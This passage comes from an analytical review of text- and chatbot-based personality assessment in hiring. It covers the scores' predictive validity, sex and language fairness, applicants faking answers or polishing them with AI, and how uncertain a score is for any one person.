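*Beyond Scales and Essays* reports that, among its 189 participants, scores from the chatbot interview improved the prediction of subjective health and perceived job performance beyond what both the questionnaire and the short essays achieved. Both outcomes are self-ratings, so a cheerful or confident way of talking could have contributed to the gain. The gain is harder to dismiss because the questionnaire shares some of that bias, but a conversation may still pick up parts of a person's outlook that a questionnaire misses.

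Sylvara and colleagues found that text-based scores did not improve predictions of job performance, which they measured with three statements such as "I am very competent at what I do". The scores did help predict citizenship behaviour, which means doing helpful things at work beyond one's duties. Zero-shot scores for Agreeableness explained 4% more of the variance than self-ratings alone among the students, and 8% more among the working adults. Scores from embeddings trained to match human raters added 10% among the working adults but no significant amount among the students.

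These were the best results from 120 tests, which covered five traits, six outcomes, two groups of people and two ways of scoring. Twenty of the tests found a statistically significant gain, and chance alone would produce about six. That is encouraging, but the tests overlap heavily, and only two of the gains appeared in both groups with the same scoring method. At least 15 of the 20 came from the 88 working adults. In a group that small, a gain usually has to be around 4% of the variance to reach significance, so the significant gains there are probably overestimates.

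The citizenship results have other problems. The interview asked about past behaviour at work, and the outcome questionnaire asked, for example, how often the person had helped new employees settle in. Someone who often does this will have an example to give in the interview, so the chatbot may have already collected some of what the questionnaire measured. The students answered the same questionnaire, although Sylvara and colleagues did not expect them to have jobs.

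The analysis also seems to have taken one trait at a time, so it tested only whether the text-based Agreeableness score improved predictions over self-rated Agreeableness alone. Since the chatbot scores separated the traits poorly, some of the gain could come from Extraversion or another trait that the questionnaire had already measured. Entering all five self-ratings before adding the text-based score would be a better test.

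### Grades, supervisors and job levels

Outcomes reported by other people or recorded by institutions avoid most of these problems. The most encouraging result is from Fan and colleagues' chatbot. Its scores had low criterion validity overall, but *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports that they improved on self-ratings in predicting students' grades and peers' ratings of how well the students had adjusted to college. Sylvara and colleagues add that the gain for academic performance remained after accounting for scores on the ACT, a college admission test.

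In the Swiss interviews from which Sylvara and colleagues took their questions, interviewers' personality ratings also improved the prediction of performance beyond self-ratings and a test of verbal ability. This suggests that answers to such questions can contain information that a questionnaire misses. But the interviewers could see and hear the people they rated, so the result doesn't show that a program could do the same from a transcript.

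Text-based scores predicted supervisors' ratings poorly in *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview* (Liu, 2023). Liu trained models on chatbot interviews with 1,043 employees and tested them on 74 managers whose supervisors had rated their performance, helpfulness and misconduct. When the models were trained on each person's answers joined into one text, their scores had practically no relation to the ratings. Training each trait's model only on answers to the questions about that trait made the trait scores much more distinct from one another, but they still predicted the ratings poorly. With 74 managers, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, so it could have missed a useful relation.

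*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, the Serbian and Montenegrin study, found no predictive value either. It included 45 applicants for two positions at a bank and 114 other professionals. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked them 15 questions, one for each facet of the Big Five, and scored their answers. The scores agreed fairly well with a questionnaire for Conscientiousness (0.45), Extraversion (0.44) and Openness (0.36), but less well for Agreeableness (0.26) and hardly at all for Neuroticism (0.09).

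None of the five scores significantly predicted a person's level of education or whether they held a management or executive post. Adding the scores to the questionnaire did not improve the predictions.

This is weaker evidence against text-based scores than it seems. The participants reported their own education and job level, and most had presumably finished their education years before they talked to the chatbot. A person's current position also depends on age, luck and the local job market, and is a poor measure of how well they do the work. None of the 45 applicants held a management or executive post, and the analysis controlled for being an applicant, so the test for job level effectively depends on the other 114 people.

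The study's conclusion that the questionnaire consistently did better is too strong. The questionnaire did not significantly predict job level either. It predicted education through Conscientiousness, but the comparison was with the least educated group, which had only 17 people.

### Choices that researchers recorded

The closest thing to a direct test of behaviour is a study of well-being and cooperation, *Computational Language Assessments of Harmony in Life* (Kjell, Daukantaitė and Sikström, 2021). Participants described with ten words whether their lives were in harmony, and a program scored the answers by how similar their embeddings were to those of words that describe harmony. Participants also filled in a five-item harmony scale. They then received a dollar and could give any part of it to a partner (actually a computer), for whom it would double in value.

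Among the 181 participants, the amount given correlated at 0.18 with the text-based score and at 0.06 with the rating scale. Kjell and colleagues present this as the first evidence that such text-based assessments can be more valid than rating scales when judged against actual behaviour.

However, this evidence is weak. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, given the 0.45 correlation between the two measures. The answers' similarity to words for *disharmony* also correlated positively with giving, and more strongly (0.27). When the program subtracted the disharmony score from the harmony score, the correlation fell to 0.05, no better than the rating scale's.

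The advantage was clearer among the 96 people a separate test classified as prosocial, where the correlations were 0.35 for the text and 0.04 for the scale. Kjell and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect in this group. But participants took that test after the game, so their own behavior in it or their supposed partner's could have affected who was classified as prosocial.

Harmony in life is also not a personality trait. No published study seems to have scored Openness or Agreeableness from free-text answers and then recorded how the same people behaved in a game or when asked to make a real donation.

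Such a study would be easy to design. The delivery driver who shouted at a colleague and held a grudge for two years should get a low score for HEXACO Agreeableness. If the score is right, people like this driver should reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The score should be much less useful for predicting how much they give away in the dictator game, because that depends more on Honesty-Humility. If it predicted both choices equally well, the program would probably be measuring general niceness. For Openness, researchers could record which of several unfamiliar topics people choose to read about without being asked.

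### Could text predict behaviour better than self-ratings?

Some researchers hope that text will prove a better measure than self-ratings, even though the two agree only moderately. Sylvara and colleagues cite Connelly and Ones's finding that other people's ratings predict outcomes better than self-ratings do, and a program that reads someone's answers also rates them from the outside. However, the people whose ratings predict better have often observed the person for years.

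Free text also contains more information than ratings. For the review *Beyond rating scales*, Kjell and colleagues asked 100 people how they were feeling and then had them rate 20 emotions. The open answers held 4.8 times as much information as the ratings, based on a measure of how varied the responses were. But the review points out that the extra information may be irrelevant to what one wants to measure. For example, a detailed account of a football match may reveal nothing about the writer's patience.

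A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for text to win. Suppose behaviour depends only on the true trait, and the errors in the text-based score are unrelated to those in the self-rating. Then

$$r_{\text{text, behaviour}} = \frac{r_{\text{text, self}} \times r_{\text{self, behaviour}}}{a^2}$$

where *a* is the correlation between self-ratings and the true trait. As before, the correlation between self-ratings and close acquaintances' ratings can serve as an estimate of a², which gives 0.56 for Openness and 0.47 for Agreeableness. The table combines these values with Dai and colleagues' correlations and assumes that the questionnaire predicts some behaviour at 0.20.

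| What the text-based score contains | Openness: correlation with behaviour | Agreeableness: correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant beyond the self-rating | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Independent evidence about the trait | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Enough to beat the questionnaire | above 0.20 | above 0.20 |

Under these assumptions, the text-based score would add something to the questionnaire but would not beat it. To beat it, a² would have to be lower than the correlation between text and self-ratings, which is 0.45 for Openness and 0.28 for Agreeableness. Self-ratings would then have to be considerably less accurate than their agreement with friends' ratings suggests. A model trained on self-ratings also learns some of their errors, which makes the questionnaire even harder to beat.

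Text could still predict behaviour better than the questionnaire if it revealed something relevant besides the trait. A long, careful answer shows effort and skill with words, both of which help students get good grades. Fan and colleagues found a gain beyond ACT scores, which makes verbal ability a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out effort. A university might value the better prediction whatever its source, but the improvement would not mean that the program had measured Openness more accurately than the questionnaire.

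To settle the question, researchers would need to collect free-text answers and a full questionnaire from the same people and fix the scoring method in advance. Later, someone who had seen neither set of responses would record what those people do. The text-based score would have to predict the behaviour better than the questionnaire, by more than chance could explain, and do so again in a new sample. Nobody seems to have shown this for Openness or Agreeableness, and according to the University of Michigan release, it is still unknown whether AI could outperform self-reports in predicting major life outcomes. If the text-based score correlated with behaviour at 0.30 and the questionnaire at 0.20, detecting the difference reliably would take about 800 people. Kjell and colleagues had 181 players in their game, and Liu had 74 managers.

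## Are the scores fair, and can they be faked?

A correlation for a whole sample doesn't show whether a program is more accurate for some people than for others. A program with an overall correlation of 0.40 may be much more accurate for people who write like those in its training data than for everyone else. It may also be less accurate when people have a reason to make a good impression.

### A gap in averages and a gap in accuracy

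A program can give two groups different average scores and still work equally well for both. Suppose women rate their own Openness at 3.25 on average and men at 3.35, and a program gives each group the same average as its self-ratings. The program has reproduced the difference in self-ratings, which is no reason to trust a woman's score less than a man's.

A score works worse for a group only if its errors are larger for that group. The program may rank the group's members poorly, or it may score them all too low compared with a better measure. It can rank members poorly even when groups have the same average score, so equal averages don't show that a program is fair.

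Poor ranking can also keep people from getting jobs. For example, two equally large groups might have the same average Openness, but a program's scores might correlate with self-ratings at 0.40 in one group and 0.20 in the other. Predictions from uninformative text bunch around the average, so the second group's scores would have half the spread. If an employer invited the top-scoring tenth of all applicants, only about one in seven of those invited would come from the second group.

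### Sex differences in InterviewBERT's scores

Dai and colleagues report average self-ratings for women and men, and average predicted scores for a separate group of 5,673 women and 5,760 men. The table shows women's averages minus men's.

| Trait | Self-ratings, in points | Self-ratings, in SDs | Predicted, in points | Predicted, in SDs (as printed) | Predicted, in SDs (from the t statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
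| Honesty-Humility | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Emotionality | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Openness to Experience | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.17 |

In points on the five-point scale, every gap is smaller in the predicted scores. The Openness gap, for example, shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. But in standard deviations, the printed figures show it growing from 0.20 to 0.31, because the predicted scores vary so little. If their standard deviation is 0.13, a gap of 0.04 is almost a third of it.

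When an employer ranks people, the effect of a gap between women and men depends on its size in standard deviations. If equal numbers of women and men apply and scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations leaves women with 41% of the places in the top tenth, and a gap of 0.31 leaves them with 37%. So a difference of 0.04 points could keep out more women than the 0.10-point difference in self-ratings would.

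However, the printed figures may be wrong. The t statistic, which divides a difference by its standard error, gives the same gap in standard deviations by another route:

$$d = t\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{women}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{men}}}}$$

For Openness, t is −8.87, so the gap should be −0.17, slightly smaller than in self-ratings, instead of −0.31. The correlation of 0.45 implies that predicted Openness has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which fits the t statistic. But the same check for Agreeableness gives a standard deviation of 0.13, which fits the printed figure, so it is unclear which statistic is wrong. The self-ratings and predictions also come from different applicants, who may have wanted different jobs.

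The gaps in points avoid this problem, and they suggest that the program responds to more than the trait. If men and women with the same self-rating wrote alike, the gap in predicted scores would be

$$\text{gap in predictions} = r^2 \times \text{gap in self-ratings}$$

For Openness, this gives 0.02 points, half of what Dai and colleagues found. For Agreeableness, it gives 0.002, a tenth of the 0.02 they found. Rounding and the change of sample make these comparisons rough, but are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The program has probably learned some writing habits that differ between women and men with the same personality. Using these habits makes its predictions slightly more accurate on average, but it also means that a woman and a man who rate themselves as equally open will tend to get slightly different scores.

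Dai and colleagues point out that their sex differences mostly resemble those in questionnaire research, although they acknowledge that a very large study did not find men higher in Openness. The resemblance is mildly reassuring about the average scores, but checking whether the scores are equally accurate for women and men would require a separate correlation for each. The test data for Openness should have included about 850 women and 750 men, enough to reliably detect a drop from 0.45 in one sex to about 0.33 in the other, but they do not report the two correlations.

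### Gender, looks, age and education in video interviews

Zhang and colleagues studied 685 mock applicants and compared group differences in the programs' scores with those in observers' ratings and self-ratings. The table shows gender differences as women's average minus men's, in standard deviations, and shows how attractiveness and education correlate with the trait scores. Raters judged attractiveness from three snippets of four or five seconds each.

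| Source of the scores | Gender: Extraversion | Gender: Conscientiousness | Attractiveness: Extraversion | Attractiveness: Conscientiousness | Education: Extraversion | Education: Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Observers | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
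| Trained network | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Women scored higher than men on both traits in every row. For Extraversion, the gap was at least three times as large in the observers' ratings and all three programs' scores as in self-ratings. Zhang and colleagues cite a large international study in which women and men hardly differed on this trait (0.08). The women may have given livelier answers in these interviews, or the observers and the programs may share a stereotype, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

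The trained network's scores show the effect of a narrow spread more clearly than Dai and colleagues' figures do, because the network and the observers assessed the same people. For Extraversion, the network's gender gap was larger than the observers' in standard deviations (0.44 against 0.31) but less than half as large in points (about 0.12 against 0.26). For Conscientiousness, the network's gap was slightly smaller than the observers' in points but much larger in standard deviations.

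Attractiveness affected the observers' ratings most. Their Extraversion ratings correlated with it at 0.25, about twice as much as self-ratings did. The programs read only transcripts, and their Extraversion scores correlated with attractiveness about as much as self-ratings did. This is an advantage of scoring text, provided that nobody trains the program on ratings from people who saw the video. For Conscientiousness, the network's correlation of 0.16 is close to the observers' 0.15, so training on the observers' ratings may have passed some of their preference for attractive people to the network.

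Age made almost no difference, with no correlation above 0.08 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues remark that GPT-4 rated older candidates higher on Extraversion, but that correlation is only 0.008. They describe the links with education as weak and generally not significant. The links are weak, but in a sample of 685 a correlation above about 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance, and all five correlations between education and Conscientiousness exceed that. The correlation for the network's Conscientiousness ratings was about twice the one for self-ratings.

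Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language models showed less bias than the network because they were trained on far more text. The results only partly fit this explanation, since the gender gap in Extraversion was significantly wider in GPT-3.5's scores than in self-ratings. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Ji and others in which GPT-3.5 was more likely to rate men than women low on Openness, whereas InterviewBERT gave men higher Openness scores. A fairness check on one program therefore doesn't show that another is fair, even for the same trait.

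None of these comparisons measures accuracy within a group. GPT-4 could reproduce the observers' gender gap exactly and still be much less accurate at ranking men than at ranking women.

### Other languages and second-language writers

Most of the accuracy figures come from people writing or speaking English. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, a Serbian and Montenegrin study, agreement with a questionnaire was within the usual range for English on every trait except Neuroticism, where there was almost no agreement. The study had no English-speaking group that answered the same questions, so language is only one possible reason for the low agreement on Neuroticism.

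Researchers can also translate the answers first. Sylvara and colleagues used a speech recognition program to turn their Swiss German interviews into English, because most language models learn mainly from English. Bilingual speakers checked the translations. The team trained its models on these translations but left them out of the validity tests, so the results can't show whether translation removed signs of personality, such as how bluntly someone disagrees.

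Writing in a second language creates a different difficulty. Suppose the café worker's English was limited:

> Saturday the baker is sick. I come at five and make new bread, first time for me. Very busy, but we open on time.

The event and the evidence of Openness are the same. But this answer contains none of the toy model's three words ("help", "tried" and "recipe"), so the model gives it the starting value of 3.20 instead of the original answer's 3.59. A current language model would almost certainly recognise the untried bread as evidence of Openness, but it might still score the writer lower for plain phrasing if it treats a rich vocabulary as a sign of the trait.

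Dai and colleagues excluded answers of fewer than 50 words, so their published correlations leave out some of the people most at risk of an unfair score. People who write slowly in English are more likely to fall below that limit, and the correlation of 0.45 for Openness doesn't apply to answers that short.

Medical Xpress (2023) quoted Sun, a co-author of Fan and colleagues' chatbot study, as saying that researchers still needed to find out whether such scores are fair to minority groups. This is hard to test because it requires large samples. Reliably detecting that a program's scores correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.45 in one group and only 0.35 in another takes about 1,100 people per group, all of whom have given free-text answers and completed the questionnaire.

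### What faking does to a questionnaire

In psychology, "faking" means deliberately trying to look better than one is. People told to make a good impression can raise their scores on ordinary personality questionnaires, because for most statements it is obvious which answer an employer would like.

Exaggeration can change how people rank because not everyone exaggerates equally. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate by König and others that 32% of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. The estimate comes from a randomised response survey, in which a chance device such as a die determines whether a person answers truthfully or gives a fixed reply. Nobody can tell what one person's answer means, but the researchers know the odds and can calculate the share of the whole group who exaggerate.

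If that 32% raised their scores by half a standard deviation, they would make up about half of the top tenth. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* explains that faking also makes scales for different traits correlate more strongly. A program trained on applicants' self-ratings learns from these distorted scores.

### Are text-based scores harder to fake?

Faking a free-text answer takes more than ticking a different box. The delivery driver who shouted at a colleague and held a grudge for two years would have to invent another story:

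> A colleague blamed me for a broken parcel. I asked him to go through the delivery log with me and we found the mistake. We often have lunch together now.

That isn't very hard, though, and a program that reads only the text can't check it. The main protection is that applicants may not know which trait a question targets. The trait is easier to guess from a question about unfair treatment than from one about helping a team, so the questions that bring out a trait best may also be the easiest to fake.

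*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* provides the most direct evidence that chatbot scores resist faking. It compared 33 candidates for jobs at a bank with 33 other professionals of similar age, sex, education and job level. The candidates scored 4.6 points higher on a 13-item scale of admirable but unlikely conduct. They also rated themselves higher on four traits in the personality questionnaire: Agreeableness (by 0.65 points), Extraversion (0.61), Conscientiousness (0.46) and Openness (0.45). The two groups' chatbot scores did not differ significantly on any trait.

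The article draws too strong a conclusion when it says that the chatbot, unlike the questionnaire, is not susceptible to this bias. A study with 33 people in each group will miss a true shift of half a standard deviation about half the time. The study also never tested whether the questionnaire scores shifted more than the chatbot scores, which is the comparison the conclusion depends on.

The candidates may also have had less reason to impress the chatbot. Before the session, they learned that a consultant would write reports based on the traits measured by the psychometric tests. Some may have treated the chat, which came after the tests, as an extra. All the candidates came from the bank, but few of the other professionals did, so differences between bankers and other people could also have affected the result.

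A score can be hard to fake simply because it measures so little. Random numbers would also show no clear difference between candidates and other professionals. This matters most for Neuroticism, which the chatbot hardly measured. The lack of a clear shift is more encouraging for Extraversion and Conscientiousness, where the chatbot's scores agreed fairly well with the questionnaire.

In *How to Trick AI* (Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues, 2020), 21 people chatted with a customer service bot that estimated their Big Five traits from their words. They then repeated the conversation while trying to disguise their personality, with a prize of 50 euros for whoever changed their profile most. The most popular tactic was to write longer or shorter messages. Scores moved by an average of 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the trait.

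The participants' original scores were close together, so those changes are larger than they seem. For Extraversion and Conscientiousness, each person's first and second profiles differed about as much as if the second had come from a stranger. Either the disguise worked almost completely on these traits or the scores were unreliable to begin with. Völkel and colleagues had no group that repeated the chat honestly, so one can't tell which. The bot's scores did not correlate significantly with self-ratings, which suggests they were unreliable. Its users were also trying to look different, whereas a job applicant tries to look better.

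### Do people exaggerate more when a program is judging?

The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers who recorded video interviews. Those who knew that an AI system would evaluate them reported exaggerating more than those who expected a human, and analysis of their videos supported this. The AI system gave people who embellished their qualifications ratings as high as those of people who honestly described the same ones, while human evaluators generally rated the embellishers lower.

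These were ratings of interviews, not of traits, but the same weakness would affect a text-based score for Agreeableness. The finding also makes it less certain that chatbots reduce faking. People may find it harder to fake a written answer than a tick in a box, but they may also try harder to fake when they think a machine is less likely to notice. *Do job candidates fake to AI* (2025) found that AI interviewers increased applicants' intention to fake, partly because people thought AI was worse than humans at detecting it. A warning from a senior executive changed the strength of the effect. However, the study measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than behaviour.

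Explaining the assessment helped in the Georgia study. One group learned that the system would look at facial expressions, sentiment and keywords and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. This group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator. Employers often fear that such explanations will help applicants cheat, and according to the University of Georgia's account, other research supports that concern. The result may depend on how much detail applicants get, since knowing that a system rates personality is less useful to a faker than knowing that the third question measures forgiveness.

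### Answers written or polished with AI

A language model can now do the inventing. Applicants may ask it for a complete answer, or write their own and have it improved. Suppose the delivery driver chose the second option and got this back:

> A colleague wrongly blamed me for a damaged parcel, and I reacted more strongly than I should have. It taught me the value of staying calm, and we now have a professional working relationship.

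Nothing in this version is plainly false, but it describes the shouting as a strong reaction and two years of near silence as a professional relationship, and it adds regret that wasn't in the original. The original answer showed low Patience and Forgivingness, but a program could reasonably score this version above average on both. The driver may not have intended to fake anything.

An applicant who wants a particular score, such as high agreeableness, can probably get it by having a language model write the answers. In Wigler and colleagues' study, another model could recover the intended HEXACO scores from machine-written life stories.

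Hirevue's *Do Cheaters Prosper* (2025) says that only a small minority of candidates cheat. Hirevue sells video interviews and ways of detecting cheating in them, so it has an interest in reassuring employers. The claim also depends on what counts as cheating, and Hirevue finds it hard to decide whether practising with a career coach or keeping notes open in another tab should count.

In *Gen AI & Interviews*, Callen reports that the recruitment company PeopleScout had seen little sign of disruption in its yearly assessment data since free AI tools appeared, but calls the potential for manipulation undeniable. Stable yearly figures are weak evidence that individual scores are genuine, because the same share of applicants could pass each year even if AI users replaced people who wrote their own answers.

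A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share p of applicants submit AI-written answers whose scores are unrelated to their traits and are m standard deviations higher on average. If the program's correlation with the trait is r for everyone else, and both groups have the same traits and the same spread of scores, the overall correlation is

$$r_{\text{overall}} = \frac{(1-p)\,r}{\sqrt{1+p(1-p)\,m^2}}$$

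With r at 0.45 and 30% of applicants using AI, the correlation falls to 0.32 if AI brings no advantage (m = 0) and to 0.29 if it raises scores by one standard deviation. A company that monitored only the correlation would hardly notice the difference, but that advantage would raise AI users' share of the places in the top tenth from 30% to about 70%.

The assumptions are pessimistic in one respect, because people who use AI only to polish their writing still choose the story, and that choice carries information about them. Polishing could make scores fairer to second-language writers if it removed differences in grammar and vocabulary without changing the events described. Researchers could test this by having the same people answer with and without AI, then comparing both sets of scores with those from a confidential questionnaire that nobody has a reason to fake.

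Much of the older evidence predates chatbots that can write an applicant's answers. Dai and colleagues submitted their article in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, so their correlations come from applicants who did not have it. Park and colleagues' Facebook model and the studies in Moreno and colleagues' meta-analysis also predate ChatGPT. Sapia guarded against ordinary cheating by rotating its questions and flagging plagiarised answers. But a plagiarism check detects text that someone has used before, and a language model can write a new answer for every applicant.

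Using a language model to answer is harder when speaking than when typing, which gives spoken diaries and recorded interviews some protection against faking. That protection is far from complete, because a candidate at a computer can get an answer from ChatGPT during the interview and read it aloud.

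## How sure can anyone be about one person?

Even if an applicant writes every answer honestly and without help, a text-based score leaves a lot of doubt about their traits. A correlation describes a whole sample, but it can be used with the average and standard deviation of the self-ratings to calculate how far one person's self-rating is likely to be from the program's estimate.

### From a correlation to a range

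Suppose InterviewBERT places the café worker one standard deviation above the average applicant on Openness. Among Dai and colleagues' applicants, self-rated Openness averaged 3.30 with a standard deviation of 0.49, and the best model's scores correlated with it at 0.45. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the expected self-rating for someone z standard deviations above the average is

$$\text{expected self-rating} = \text{average} + r \times z \times \text{SD} = 3.30 + 0.45 \times 1 \times 0.49 = 3.52$$

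People with the same text-based score don't all rate themselves at 3.52. Their self-ratings scatter around it with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SD} \times \sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.49 \times 0.893 = 0.44$$

In a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The café worker's self-rating should therefore be within 0.86 points of 3.52, or between 2.66 and 4.38. The same steps for Agreeableness give an even wider range.

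| Applicant one SD above average on the text-based score | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with self-ratings | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Average self-rating (SD) | 3.30 (0.49) | 3.89 (0.48) |
| Expected self-rating | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Remaining SD | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 95% range | 2.66 to 4.38 | 3.12 to 4.93 |
| Chance of a below-average self-rating | 31% | 39% |

The café worker's score is compatible with both ends of the Openness range. An applicant at the bottom has lower self-rated openness than 90% of applicants, and one at the top has higher self-rated openness than 98%.

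Without any text, the best guess for every applicant would be 3.30, give or take 0.96. Reading five to seven answers narrows that range by 11% for Openness and by 4% for Agreeableness. Halving the range would require a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and measured scores.

The bell curve is an approximation, and it fits poorly for traits on which most applicants rate themselves near the top of the scale. For Conscientiousness, the same calculation gives a range of 3.72 to 5.25, but the highest possible score is 5.

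Other sources of information also leave wide ranges. The table below applies the Openness figures to the correlations that Lee and Ashton found for close acquaintances and Henry and colleagues found when people retook the questionnaire about two weeks later. The row for 0.70 is hypothetical.

| What one knows about the person | Correlation | 95% range for self-rated Openness | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
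|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | ±0.96 | 50% |
| InterviewBERT's score | 0.45 | ±0.86 | 65% |
| A close acquaintance's rating | 0.56 | ±0.80 | 69% |
| Score from a much better program | 0.70 | ±0.69 | 75% |
| Their own earlier questionnaire | 0.88 | ±0.46 | 84% |

A friend of five years predicts a person's exact score only slightly better than the program does, so much of this doubt applies to human judges too. The person's earlier questionnaire predicts it far better, but it has the advantage that the same person answered the same questions.

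### Comparing two applicants

The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher self-rating. For bell curves, it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. For Openness the angle is 0.467, and 0.467 divided by 3.142 is 0.149, which gives 65%. For Agreeableness the result is 59%.

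The formula comes from geometry. The program orders two people correctly when the difference between their text-based scores has the same sign as the difference between their self-ratings. These two differences also correlate at r. If we plot them against each other and rescale the plot so that every direction from the centre is equally likely, the formula gives the share of directions in which the signs match.

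Employers seldom compare two random people, though. If one applicant scores a standard deviation above the average for Openness and another a standard deviation below, the program ranks them correctly 76% of the time (66% for Agreeableness). But finalists usually have similar scores. When their Openness scores are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the program ranks them correctly 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

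Suppose the employer instead invites the top tenth on text-based Openness. Of every 100 people invited, about 29 would also be in the top tenth by self-rating, compared with ten if the employer invited people at random. For Agreeableness, it would be about 21. An employer who hires thousands of people and needs open ones could benefit from those odds. But the employer would also turn away about 71 of every 100 applicants in the top tenth by self-rating, and an applicant's text-based score doesn't show whether they are one of them.

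### Why the same score can work for large groups

Researchers can get useful results about groups from scores this inaccurate, because averaging over many people cancels out errors that are unrelated to one another.

Imagine free-text answers from 2,000 people in each of two towns, where people in the first town rate their Openness 0.10 points higher on average. That is a fifth of a standard deviation. If writing and self-ratings are linked in the same way in both towns, the text-based scores will differ by 0.45 times as much, or 0.09 of their own standard deviation. For one person from each town, this is almost useless, since the person from the first town gets the higher score only 53% of the time. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, however, is

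$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.032$$

standard deviations. The expected gap is nearly three times that, so the program will put the towns in the right order more than 99% of the time.

A researcher using a questionnaire needs about 390 people per town to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. With text-based scores, that number grows by a factor of 1/r², to about 1,900 for Openness and 5,000 for Agreeableness. Samples that large may still be practical if the people have already written the text for some other reason.

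The size of the gap needs correcting too. A model trained on squared error would show a gap of about 0.02 points between the towns, because it shrinks differences by r². Dividing by r² recovers the true 0.10-point gap, but only if the model works the same way in both towns.

An error that affects everyone in one town does not cancel out, however many people take part. If one town answered a question about hobbies and the other answered one about deadlines, the gap between them might reflect only the questions. Bias against a group has the same effect, and a large sample makes the wrong result look very certain.

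### Do the models know when they are wrong?

The ranges above treat every applicant's score as equally uncertain, although some answers contain more evidence than others. A program would be much more useful for judging individuals if it could distinguish well-supported scores from guesses.

In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o to give a confidence value from 0 to 1 with each Big Five score. They used essays by 2,347 psychology students and Twitter messages from 294 people, most of whom supplied 100 each. The table shows the average confidence and the correlation with self-ratings.

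| Trait | Essays: confidence | Essays: correlation | Twitter: confidence | Twitter: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Neuroticism | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

On Twitter, GPT-4o was most confident about Extraversion and Openness, the two traits it predicted worst. Its Openness scores had no detectable relation to self-ratings. On the essays, confidence and accuracy were both highest for Neuroticism and lowest for Agreeableness, but the five correlations with self-ratings are so close together that their order could easily be due to chance.

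Piastra and Catellani also kept only the individual essay scores for which GPT-4o's confidence was above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the remaining scores became, if anything, less accurate. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when it rated a trait as high, whether or not the student agreed.

That test has a weakness: it measured how close GPT-4o's scores were to the students' self-ratings, not how well they ranked the students. GPT-4o rated the students far too high on Neuroticism, averaging 0.36 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, while their self-ratings averaged −0.01. The scores it gave with more confidence might still have ranked students better than those it gave with less.

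The Twitter messages provide a more convincing test. When the researchers gave GPT-4o fewer messages per person, the correlations fell toward zero for every trait. Confidence also fell, but it stayed fairly high even when the scores were worthless. An employer who relied on that confidence would have had no warning that an applicant had written too little.

GPT-4o's May 2024 version is now several generations old, and stronger models may judge their own uncertainty better.

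### Measuring the doubt and declining to score

Conformal prediction is one way to estimate the uncertainty without using the model's own confidence estimate. It needs a few hundred people with known self-ratings who played no part in training. The developer scores their answers, sorts the errors by size and finds the value that 95% of the errors stay below. If that value is 0.86, each new applicant's score gets a range of plus or minus 0.86. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, but new applicants have to resemble the people used to set the range.

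Doing this separately for short and long answers would show how much wider the range should be for short ones. It would also show whether the program's ranges are too narrow for some people, for example if its 95% range contains only 85% of their self-ratings.

Giving every applicant an Openness score of 3.30, plus or minus 0.96, would be right 95% of the time but useless, because everyone would get the same range. So a program also needs a rule for when to give no score. For example, it could give a score only when reading the applicant's answers makes the range at least a tenth narrower than it would be without them. InterviewBERT's Openness scores would just pass on average, and its Agreeableness scores would fail.

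Dai and colleagues' 50-word minimum is simpler than checking an answer for statements that bear on the trait, but checking would be better because a long answer can contain none. Declining to score creates a problem in hiring, because employers may treat a missing score as a bad one.

### What European law allows

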